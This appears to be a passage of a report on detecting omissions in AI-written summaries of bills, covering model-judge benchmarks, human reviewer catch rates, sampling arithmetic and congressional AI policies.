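Averaging scores by argument makes an argument with two facts count as much as one with ten. For a bill, averaging by provision would similarly stop a long definition from outweighing a one-line exemption. Labeling missing facts separately from contradicted ones also shows the writer whether to add a sentence or correct one.

On a set of 100 opinions, the best of eight small models covered 68 percent of this material, compared with 99 percent for the human reference summaries. The largest of the eight had 14 billion parameters, so the result doesn't indicate how today's leading models would do.

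The evidence that the score matches expert opinion is modest. On 87 summaries, the score had a correlation of 0.59 with the average rating of two legal experts, compared with 0.54 for ROUGE-1 and 0.48 for ROUGE-L. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.46 before the researchers removed the summaries that the two had rated more than one point apart.

ROUGE-L did far better here than its 0.11 on legal questions at Thomson Reuters, possibly because Elaraby and Litman compared each summary with the labelled arguments instead of an ordinary reference. Even a crude count of matching words may work tolerably with a good list of what the summary should include, but the score doesn't show a writer which exception to put back.

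*JUDGEBERT*, a small model that needs no list, compares a legal sentence with a simplified version and estimates how well the simplification keeps the legal details and exceptions. Its training data came from 297 pairs of French insurance texts that five law students had rated from 1 to 10. On pairs held back for testing, its ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' average, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore, a general measure of similarity. None of its ratings exceeded the students' average, whereas BERTScore's did for 82 percent of the pairs.

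A second version reached 0.97, but the researchers had added pairs of identical and unrelated sentences to the data. Those easy pairs also raised BERTScore's result to 0.94, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the second version handles close cases, such as a missing limit. Only the second version reliably gave identical sentences the top mark and unrelated ones the bottom mark. Both versions were tested only on insurance texts.

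A more basic obstacle to using the tool on a whole bill is that it compares pairs of sentences, and an exemption that the summary omits has no matching sentence. The tool is better suited to checking whether a plain-language version of one element still has the same legal effect. In the New Zealand amendment, for instance, it might help detect the difference between a notice that requires an agency's agreement and one that requires an official to be satisfied that the agency agrees.

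The students' ratings also show how hard it is to judge legal meaning on a scale. Their agreement was only 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance, so the model learned to predict an average of conflicting opinions. The students saw each text without the rest of the contract, and some rated far more strictly than others. Asking them whether a named policyholder would be paid, and how much, might have produced more agreement than asking for a mark out of ten. An inexpensive experiment could test this by giving two groups of law students the same sentence pairs and asking one group to rate them on a scale and the other to decide concrete cases.

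## Using a second model to look for omissions

An institution that produces thousands of summaries will want software to do some of the checking. The usual choice is a model judge, which receives the bill, the summary and an instruction to report faults, and returns a verdict or a score. Model judges are fairly good at finding statements that the source contradicts or doesn't contain, but much worse at finding omissions. They find more omissions when asked many specific questions instead of one open question.

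### Why "is anything missing?" is hard to answer

When a summary omits a provision, neither a model judge nor a person checking the summary against the bill has a sentence to look up. To find the omission, the judge has to go through the bill, decide which provisions matter and look for each one in the summary. A judge asked only "Is anything missing?" has to do all of this at once, without being told which provisions to look for.

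In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler version of the task, which an ordinary file-comparison program could solve completely. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened text, and asked for the missing lines. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2 percent, and no model exceeded 40 percent on the code changes.

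Added lines were far easier to find than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted text from Harry Potter at the same rate, the three models they tried scored about 99.5 percent on the poems and at least 86 percent on the code changes. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weights different parts of its input, because a deleted line leaves no text to weight. Marking each gap with a "missing line" label raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3 percent. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the label also shows the model where to look. Labeling isn't a practical remedy, because someone would first have to know what is missing from the summary.

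*AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* tested 14 models, all now out of date. Its leaderboard lists only those 14, so it doesn't show how much newer models have improved. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can check summaries of bills, because the test used exact deletions, whereas a summary rewords its source and properly leaves out most of it. A model checking a bill summary has to recognise an exemption in different words and, if the exemption is absent, decide whether that matters.

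### What judges caught in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested judges on this harder kind of omission using their answer keys, which they built with a method that also suits bills. They made 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was complete according to the key, and the other was the same note with one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The main results cover 495 pairs and exclude five from consultations that the researchers had used to develop a prompt.

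They compared eight judge designs, which combined three choices:

- The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- It ran once, or eight times with the results combined.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Serious omissions were somewhat easier to detect. The best design scored 0.68 on critical omissions and 0.57 on peripheral ones.

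Paired discrimination is easier for the judges than everyday use, where a judge sees one note with no complete version beside it. On single notes, the same design flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the yes/no designs flagged more than 40 percent of the notes with omissions, but they also wrongly flagged about 32 percent of the sound notes.

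The judge in these tests was a GPT model with reasoning switched off, a setting that Fox and colleagues chose to match the cost and speed limits of everyday use. When they ran two of the designs on a Gemini model, both still scored much higher on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). However, one of them flagged about 20 percent of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate below 4 percent. The Gemini model's reasoning could not be switched off, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the reasoning, but it shows that the poorest results may not apply to every judge.

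### The same gap in court judgments

*TriBench-Ko* provides some evidence from law. In one of its tasks, 13 models received a Korean court judgment and a summary of it, and had to classify the summary as accurate or inaccurate. Some inaccurate summaries contained invented material, and others were missing parts that the researchers had removed because the legal result depended on them. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the answer key.

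The models answered correctly about 86 percent of the time on items that tested for invented material and 60 percent of the time on items that tested for omissions. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58 percent on both. In the earlier example, Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that correctly reported a mortgage contract as void but left out two things a lawyer would need to decide whether the judgment helps another client: the evidence about the plaintiff's mental capacity and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view.

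Several of the 13 models were small and answered "yes" to almost everything, which leads to poor results on any omission test. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, answered "yes" about half the time but still did much worse on omissions than on invented material, with F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.93 across the benchmark's four tasks. The 60 percent figure for summaries rests on only 11 source items, and the models had to answer in one word without showing their working. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the gap exists in law than of its size.

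### Remedies that failed

The easiest remedies change how someone questions the judge. In Fox and colleagues' tests, telling the judge to look for omissions, asking it for a score instead of a verdict, and asking it eight times instead of once each raised paired discrimination on omissions by only about 0.04 or 0.05 on average. None of them made the judge usable on single notes. It flagged more of the notes with omissions mainly when it also flagged more of the complete ones.

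The researchers also tested a judge they already used in production, whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line lowered the detection rate from 16 to 13 percent. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 26 percent. The false alarm rate stayed at 12 percent throughout, above the 10 percent that Fox and colleagues considered the highest acceptable rate for a working system.

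An optimiser program then repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the versions that scored better. One selected prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original in paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. Anyone who tunes a prompt on a few familiar bills could likewise see improvements that don't carry over to new bills.

Letting the judge reason at length before answering helped more. With a plain prompt, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. It also got better at detecting added and altered content, so the gap between detecting those errors and detecting omissions didn't close.

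### Listing the facts and checking each one

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues gave the judge specific things to look for. Applied to a bill, their method would work like this:

1. Models draw up a graded element list from the bill alone, much as they did for the clinical answer keys.
2. For each element, a model answers a closed question: does the summary convey this or not?
3. A fixed rule turns the answers into a decision, such as flagging the summary if any critical element is missing.

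An institution that already has an independent list for a bill can skip the first step.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions. One runs the steps separately, as above. The other combines them in a single call, with a prompt to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. An optimiser had written that prompt in an earlier search, but the prompt performed poorly until the researchers gave the model room to reason, which let it carry out the instruction. The single-call version flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

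| | Separate steps | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single call and the separate steps are both clear improvements on the eight ordinary designs, but both miss most of the omissions. The choice between them depends on how an analyst would follow up a flag. The single call finds more omissions, but an analyst checking its flag on a bill summary would have to go back to the whole text. A flag from the separate steps could name the exemption in section 4, which might take a minute to check. Several summaries of the same bill could also share one list. In the clinical test, sharing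 the list among several notes cut the cost from $0.45 to $0.14 a note.

Having the list accounts for less than a third of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When they asked for a separate verdict on each fact instead, it reached 0.79.

The final rule for flagging a note also affects how many omissions are caught. Complete notes covered 95.3 percent of the facts on their lists on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9 percent. The gap is small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the total. On one subset of the notes, with the false alarm rate held at 2.1 percent, a threshold on coverage caught 7.6 percent of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6 percent using the same verdicts. Coverage is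 therefore a poor way to find a summary that lacks an exception, though it is a reasonable way to compare summaries.

The separate-steps method may have an unfair advantage, because Fox and colleagues also built their test by listing facts from transcripts. Two results count against this. A cruder list-and-check method with different prompts had similar paired discrimination. A physician also compared the separate-steps method with the best ordinary judge on ten notes where the two disagreed, without knowing which method gave which verdict, and sided with the separate steps every time. The physician co-wrote the study, so an outside check would be more convincing.

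Checking against a list can miss invented content. An invented penalty, for example, doesn't remove anything from a summary, so a coverage score can't detect it. On added and altered content, the separate-steps version's coverage score reached only 0.66, below all eight ordinary designs, while the single call scored 0.98. An institution that used the separate-steps version would also need an ordinary support check.

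### When the missing fact appears somewhere else

Both versions fail when a fact is missing from where a reader would look for it but appears elsewhere in the note. Among 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single call flagged four. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading.

A long summary of the rental bill could have the same fault. Its "Registration" section might state that operators must register but leave out the exemption for people who let for 14 nights or fewer, which appears only under "Penalties". A checker that looks for the exemption anywhere in the summary will find it, but an exempt host who reads only the "Registration" section will think they have to register.

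It is debatable whether this counts as an omission, since someone who reads the whole summary will find the exemption. The distinction hardly matters in a 100-word summary, but matters more in a section-by-section digest that people consult for one topic. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they did not test this.

### What changed with real notes

Each note in the main test had one planted error. Fox and colleagues also ran both versions on 261 notes from *One note in three* (2026), their companion study of three commercial products that draft clinical notes. Of these, 87 had an omission that a panel of models verified, and 174 had no verified fault.

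With the thresholds unchanged, the separate steps flagged 51.7 percent of the notes with omissions, about twice as many as before, but the false alarm rate rose from 2.7 to 22.4 percent. The single call flagged 85.1 percent of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 44.2 percent. Real notes tended to leave out facts throughout, so more of them failed a strict check. Some of the false alarms may also have been real omissions that the earlier study had missed.

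Setting a new threshold on the real notes brought the single call back to 32.2 percent detection with 5.2 percent false alarms. Fox and colleagues did not reset the threshold for the version with separate steps, so no usable setting for it on real notes is known. Its flags were still informative, because in 34 of the 45 flagged notes that had a verified omission, it named the same fact the panel had verified, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

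### Other ways to find omissions

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) change one fact in the source and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. This avoids asking a judge for an opinion. If "14 nights" in the rental bill became "30 nights", the probability of a summary that mentions the 14-night exemption should fall, while that of a summary that omits it should hardly change.

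The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries and four open models. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen summary with the omission looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would again score 0.50. Averaging over several alterations of the same fact gave 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that used only the texts.

Part of that signal came from wording. With one alteration per fact, the four models scored between 0.71 and 0.78. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of changes that kept the meaning, such as "straightforward" for "simple", the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. This is a serious weakness for plain-language summaries of bills, because the signal could be stronger for a summary that copies the bill's words than for one that conveys the same exemption in everyday terms. The method also requires someone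 to name the fact in advance, and it needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. It might serve as a second opinion on a few critical elements, but it can't search a bill for exceptions that nobody has listed.

*Learning what matters from old summaries.* To decide which facts to look for, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a small model to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would reflect in the summary. They used records from 5,000 hospital admissions, most of them for training. For a new patient, the system picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one.

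Two clinicians reviewed the ten top-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 AI summaries without knowing which system had found them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system in which a language model judged importance. Both clinicians agreed on 2.8 and 0.7 of these, respectively. Many of the reported omissions were therefore real, but the share of all omissions that the system found is unknown because nobody searched the full records for the rest.

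A legislature could train a similar system on past bills and their official summaries, but the system could learn to assign low importance to the exceptions that those summaries leave out, such as the one to the $250,000 cap on grants. Lawyers would have to correct the training data or add every exception to the list of things to check.

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of finding what an answer leaves out of its source texts. The most elaborate breaks the answer and the sources into single statements and tests which statements imply which others. Another turns the texts into questions and compares the answers found in each text. The simplest gives a model all the texts at once and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

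In a human check of 50 cases, the simplest method's output was fully correct in 88 percent, the question method's in 66 percent and the statement method's in 48 percent. The simplest method's result does not necessarily contradict Fox and colleagues' finding that one open question works badly, because the method asks for a list of specific facts and so resembles their single call more than their ordinary judges. It also had a user's question to show which facts were relevant, which a judge of a general bill summary lacks.

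The simple method varied more in accuracy depending on the model used, and on long texts it sometimes failed to match statements that had the same meaning but different wording. Bills are long and plain-language summaries reword them, so both problems could occur with bills.

The statement method did worst probably because it compares statements without their context. This would be a particular problem in law, where "operators who let for 14 nights or fewer are exempt" means little without the duty it limits. The method also takes a lot of computation. For a summary with 10 statements and a bill with 40, it makes 2 × 10 × 40 + 40 × 39 = 2,360 comparisons, while checking each element once against the summary takes 40.

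### Screening 1,000 bill summaries

Suppose an institution has 1,000 bill summaries, 200 of which have a material omission. The table applies the rates from the planted clinical errors to these summaries. Those rates may not hold for statutes, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic.

| | Single call | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an omission: found | 74 | 49 |
| Summaries with an omission: missed | 126 | 151 |
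| Sound summaries wrongly flagged | 50 | 22 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 69% |
| Share of unflagged summaries with an omission | 14% | 16% |

An analyst using the single call would read 124 flagged summaries and find a real omission in 74 of them. That is a much better use of time than picking summaries at random, where one in five would have an omission. But about one in seven of the 876 summaries that passed would still have an omission. The screen can help the analyst decide which summaries to check first, but a summary that passes still needs checking if someone will rely on it.

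The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If all 200 omissions were as serious as those that Fox and colleagues graded critical, the single call would find about 118. If only 50 of the 1,000 summaries had an omission, it would find about 18 and wrongly flag 59, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. If the thresholds failed as they did on the real clinical notes, it would find about 170 of the 200 but wrongly flag 354 of the other 800.

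### What a legislature would have to test

None of these studies tested a judge on summaries of bills, so a legislature would have to measure detection and false alarms itself. It could start with summaries that lawyers have confirmed include every critical element for their intended readers. Staff would make copies of each summary, each missing one exception, limit on an exception, scope condition or definition, and run the screen on the original and the copies. They would also need to check that each fact was removed cleanly. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44 percent of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. In a bill summary, a leftover phrase such as "non-exempt operators" would reveal that an exemption was missing.

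Planted omissions are not enough, as the clinical thresholds showed. The legislature would also need lawyers to check AI summaries of real bills for omissions without seeing the screen's results. It should set the threshold on one group of bills and measure the rates on another.

The second group has to be fairly large. The false alarm rate of 2.7 percent came from 3 flags on 112 complete notes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent. Over that range, the 800 sound summaries in the example would get between about 7 and about 60 wrong flags.

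Long bills need separate results because a rule that flags any missing critical element has more chances to raise a false alarm when there are more elements. If each check independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting an element as missing, a complete summary of a bill with 10 critical elements has about a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. With 40 critical elements, the chance is about 33 percent. Amending bills also need separate results, and the judge needs the current law to assess them.

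The test also has to allow for omissions that the writer intended. A strict check would flag every short summary of a long bill, which would help nobody. If the summary has a note that states what it leaves out, the screen could flag only elements that appear in neither the summary nor the note. The legislature would then have to count how often a note, such as "some exemptions apply", was too vague to help.

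Finally, the rates apply to only one combination of model, prompt and settings. Fox and colleagues' results changed with the model and with how much reasoning it could do, so staff should rerun the test whenever a supplier replaces the model.

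## Having people check the summary

Someone who reads only the summary can judge how clear it is but can't tell whether anything is missing. Abigail Eisenstadt, a writer in the press office of the journal *Science*, ran into this problem while leading a trial of ChatGPT summaries of research papers. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*, an interview about the trial, she gave the example of a summary that doesn't mention the sample size or the fact that the study was in mice. An editor would have to read the paper to notice either omission.

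Experience helps a little in spotting omissions. A housing lawyer who knows that rental laws often exempt occasional hosts may wonder why a summary mentions no exemption. But the bill may not contain one, so the lawyer still has to check the bill.

### Three ways to review

The quickest method is a support check, in which a reviewer looks up each of the summary's statements in the bill. This catches invented statements and, by luck, some omissions. A reviewer who looks up the rental bill's 14-night exemption will probably see the one-dwelling limit on the next line, but is unlikely to see the definition of "dwelling" if it is twenty pages away.

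A reviewer can instead read the bill first, write down who must do what, who is exempt and what happens to violators, and only then read the summary. Written notes matter because someone working from memory may accept a summary that sounds about right. This method misses whatever the reviewer overlooked or thought too minor to write down, which could be a lot on a long bill.

A reviewer using an element list takes one legal element at a time and marks it as conveyed, partly conveyed or missing. Each decision is small and leaves a record that somebody else can check. As in scoring, the list should not come from the person or model that wrote the summary. Checking against the list can miss invented statements, so the reviewer should finish by checking each sentence of the summary against the legislation.

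The table estimates the time for a 10,000-word bill with 40 elements and a summary of 15 statements. It assumes that a reviewer reads legal text at 150 words a minute and takes two minutes to look up each statement, ten minutes to compare notes with the summary and one minute to write each list entry. The time for ticking off each element, about 50 seconds, comes from Fox and colleagues, whose physician reviewer answered 70 questions about clinical notes in 58 minutes. Those questions were of several kinds and came with short extracts, so the figure is only a rough guide.

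| Method | Estimated time | Catches best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary first | 30 minutes | Invented or wrong statements | Provisions that the summary doesn't touch |
| Bill first | 75 minutes | Main rules and their obvious exceptions | Details that the reviewer didn't note |
| Element list, already made | 35 minutes | Any listed element that is missing | Gaps in the list, invented statements |
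| Element list, made from scratch | 2 hours 20 minutes | The same | The same |

Reading a three-page bill first takes a few minutes and is probably enough. The list is worth the effort for long bills and for bills that will need several summaries as they change.

Reviewers who use a list need to see the whole summary, because an exemption that seems to be missing from an extract may be in the next paragraph. In one part of the clinical exercise, the physician had to decide whether ten reported omissions were real. They abstained on two, and commented on one of these that they would need to see more of the note.

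### What reviewers catch

The available detection rates come from medicine, where many doctors now edit AI drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

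Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to Epocrates. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the flawed replies unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the flawed replies and that only one physician corrected all four.

Fox and colleagues read these results as showing that physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. People may therefore not share the models' particular weakness on omissions. But the study had only four flawed replies, so one unusually obvious error could have changed the comparison. It is stronger evidence that reviewers miss many errors than that they miss both kinds equally often. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, suggests that omissions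 may be harder for people to catch too.

The physicians also had an easier source to check than a legislative analyst does, because the warning signs were in a patient's message, whereas an exemption may be on page 60 of a bill. But the physicians were trying to answer patients, and a reviewer whose only task is to look for gaps might do better.

Fox and colleagues collected two higher detection rates. In a 2026 study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4 percent of omissions, which Fox and colleagues consider an optimistic upper bound. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists found 61.8 percent on average, but they were looking for missing words that a reader could detect from the report itself. Individual radiologists' rates ranged from 42 to 92 percent, so an office with a single reviewer should measure that person's rate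 instead of assuming an average.

Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Many of those errors may have been garbled words, which are much easier to notice than an exception missing from a summary.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and six omissions. Six physicians edited the draft with the invention, and all but the least experienced removed it. For the omissions, the researchers looked at notes that six physicians had written by hand, and 21 of the 36 left out the same item as the AI draft. They took this as a sign that the missing items were not very important.

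That comparison is a sensible check on over-strict reviewers, but it is less reassuring for bills. Official summaries also leave out exceptions, such as the one to the $250,000 grant cap, and an omission that experts often make can still mislead the person it affects.

### Why reviewers stop looking

In the survey after Biro and colleagues' exercise, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They also mention heavy workloads and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief. The exercise wasn't designed to separate these explanations, so it can't show how much of the problem came from relying on AI.

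If sound drafts do make reviewers less careful, better models will make the problem worse. Reviewers who find a material omission in one summary in a hundred, rather than one in three, have less reason to keep looking. They may start to skim and then miss the few omissions that remain. An office can counter this by mixing in some summaries from which it has deliberately removed an exception. Reviewers then know there is something to find, and the office learns what share of the planted omissions they catch. It has to track these summaries so that none gets published.

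"A person reviewed it" can also describe very different amounts of work. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41 percent of those using AI notes said they corrected nearly all of them, while 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Some may have had better drafts or lower standards, and a doctor can read a note closely without changing it. But a legislature that records only that somebody approved a summary won't know how thoroughly that person checked it, so it should also record how they did the review and how long it took.

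### Whether checking saves time

*Science*'s press office, part of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), began testing ChatGPT Plus in December 2023. Over about a year, the tool summarised around 64 papers, each with three different prompts. The writers who had already summarised the same papers for reporters rated its summaries. Average scores were between 2 and 3 out of 5, according to Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Can ChatGPT help science writers*, concluded that the tool did not meet the team's standards. She told Grammar Girl that the summaries weren't hopeless, but that she would not bother with the editing they needed.

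One suggested headline was "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". The study found a correlation, which doesn't establish that obesity raises the risk. Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that she would have to read the whole study, including its methods, to spot this error, "which doesn't simplify my workload at all".

The trial is weak evidence about time, because the writers rated how suitable and compelling the summaries were, and Eisenstadt's view of the editing was a judgement rather than a measurement. The writers also knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own. The models tested are now well out of date, and the prompts included no example summaries.

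Drafts from better models should need less editing, but a reviewer still has to read the source to know whether a draft needs any. Suppose an analyst takes 67 minutes to read the 10,000-word bill and 45 minutes to write a summary, or 112 minutes in all. Reading the bill and then reviewing a perfect AI draft takes about 75 minutes, so the draft saves at most about 37 minutes, a third of the time. If corrections take longer than that, using the draft is slower than writing the summary without it. Starting with the summary saves more time, but only because the reviewer skips most of the bill.

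Measured time savings from AI-drafted replies to patients have been small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply in a New York health system. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the study behind that figure, found that staff used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that got no reply, which gave staff more to review. A legislature that automatically summarises every introduced bill could create similar reviewing work, since most of those bills never become law.

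Drafts may need less editing if the model is adapted to the people who edit them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting a model to how individual physicians communicate reduced editing by 26 percent. Training a model on past CRS summaries might likewise reduce how much CRS analysts have to edit.

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys draft bills for members, has had a worse experience with AI text. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* cites Politico's 2026 interviews with people who know the office. One of them, an unnamed adviser, said the office spent more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than it would need to draft the same bills from scratch. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns drafting rather than summarising. Warren Burke, who heads the office,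 told Congress in March that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it, so part of the problem predates AI. The office received 5.7 percent more requests in the first 13 months of this Congress than in the comparable period of the 118th, so total demand had not yet surged.

People told Politico about faults in bills, including one that defines a "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Fixing this takes time because an attorney has to find out whether the sponsor meant to exclude them. Someone checking a summary doesn't need to know what the sponsor meant, because they only have to compare the summary with the bill's text.

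Omitting the same definition could still mislead readers of the summary. "The bill gives grants to states" matches the bill's wording, so a reviewer who starts with the summary would probably approve it. An official in Washington DC, which many federal laws treat as a state, might expect a grant. A reviewer with an element list would reach the entry for the definition and see that the summary doesn't convey it.

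TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* argues that the damage comes from using a model as the only step between a policy idea and a bill. Drafters might benefit from using a model repeatedly while experts question the policy. For summaries, that would mean bringing in the reviewer when the element list is ready, because adding a missing entry takes less time than finding the omission in finished prose.

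### A sampling plan

An office that can't review everything can divide its summaries into two groups:

- *Bills near a vote.* A reviewer checks every summary against an element list before the vote. A mistake here can affect the outcome, and there may be no time to correct it. CRS already puts these bills first, as its director told the Committee on House Administration.
- *All other bills.* Software picks a random sample for the same check. Reviewers shouldn't choose the sample themselves, because they may prefer short bills or familiar subjects.

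If the office also uses a model to screen summaries, it should count the flagged ones separately. Adding them to the random sample would make the error rate look higher than it is.

A medical study provides a precedent for checking a small share of a large output. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of 7,545 AI notes (4.7 percent) for omissions and three other kinds of error, and graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause.

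Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no material omissions. If 1 percent of all the summaries had a material omission, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or 4.9 percent. The office can then say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent, provided its reviewers catch every material omission.

If they catch only half, a true rate of 2 percent would produce findings at the same pace as 1 percent did before, so the limit rises to about 2 percent. For a sample with no findings, a good approximation is:

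- upper limit = 3 ÷ (number of summaries checked × share of flawed summaries that reviewers catch)

| Share of flawed summaries caught | Upper limit after 300 checks with no findings | Checks with no findings needed for a 1 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 300 |
| Half | 2% | 600 |
| A third | 3% | 900 |
| A quarter | 4% | 1,200 |

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study would be near the bottom of the table, and the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study would be at about half. An office with 10,000 unchecked summaries could rule out having more than 100 flawed ones if its checkers caught everything, but could only rule out having more than 400 if they caught a quarter.

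Planted omissions can be used to estimate the reviewers' catch rate, but the estimate is rough if only a few are planted. Reviewers who find 20 out of 40 have an estimated catch rate of 50 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 66 percent. At 34 percent, the limit after 300 checks is about 2.9 percent. The planted omissions also have to be as hard to find as real ones, or the estimated catch rate will be too high.

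Most offices will find some material omissions. Six in 300 summaries would suggest a rate of 2 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 0.7 to 4.3 percent. If reviewers catch only half of the omissions, those figures double. The office should then look at what the six omissions have in common. If four are in summaries of amending bills, it should check more of those summaries, because one type of bill can have a higher rate than the sample as a whole. If a sample of 300 includes only 30 amending bills and reviewers find no material omissions in those summaries, the rate among amending bills could still be as high as 9.5 percent, even if the reviewers missed nothing.

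By the earlier estimates, 300 checks would take 700 hours if reviewers made every list from scratch, or about 175 hours if someone else had already made them. An office without that much time can spread the sample over a year, but it should start a new count whenever the model or the prompt changes.

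## Rules for lawmakers and staff who rely on AI summaries

A congressional office that wants staff to check AI summaries for omissions has to write its own rule. The published rules of Congress and the guidance from other parliaments deal mostly with confidential data, approved products and human responsibility for final decisions. None of them tells staff to look for exceptions, conditions or definitions that a summary has left out.

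### What the House and Senate allow

The House has had a chamber-wide AI policy since September 2024, according to the Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). The Washington Post reports that current guidance prohibits giving a chatbot sensitive material, such as constituents' information, and using one to make deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. A chatbot may still help to write a bill. The ban on finalising legislation doesn't cover summaries, because a summary is not legislation.

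The House rules package encourages the use of AI for work on legislation. It calls for tools that support "efficient legislative drafting, analysis, and comparative assessments of legislative texts", as quoted in *Next Steps on New AI Rules* by POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI.

The House's closest equivalent to a rule on omissions is a set of general principles from 2024. The Committee on House Administration wrote that AI technologies should undergo testing for "reliability, validity, and potential biases" before the House deploys them, with monitoring afterwards. This testing could cover what summaries leave out, but it applies to the product rather than to each summary, so a chatbot could pass and still omit an exemption when it summarizes a bill.

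In March 2026, the Senate's chief information officer approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with Senate data. The memo, reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, lists "summarizing information" and preparing briefing material among the routine jobs Copilot can help with. It covers data security in some detail, links to a training course and refers staff to the AI policies of the Senate and their own office, but it contains no instruction to check the chatbot's output.

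The approvals came under an October 2025 framework with one tier for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The framework grades risk by what goes into the chatbot, so an introduced bill, which is public, would presumably fall in the lower tier even if a senator were about to vote based on the summary. Neither the framework nor the Senate's AI policy is public, so either could contain a review requirement that outsiders can't see.

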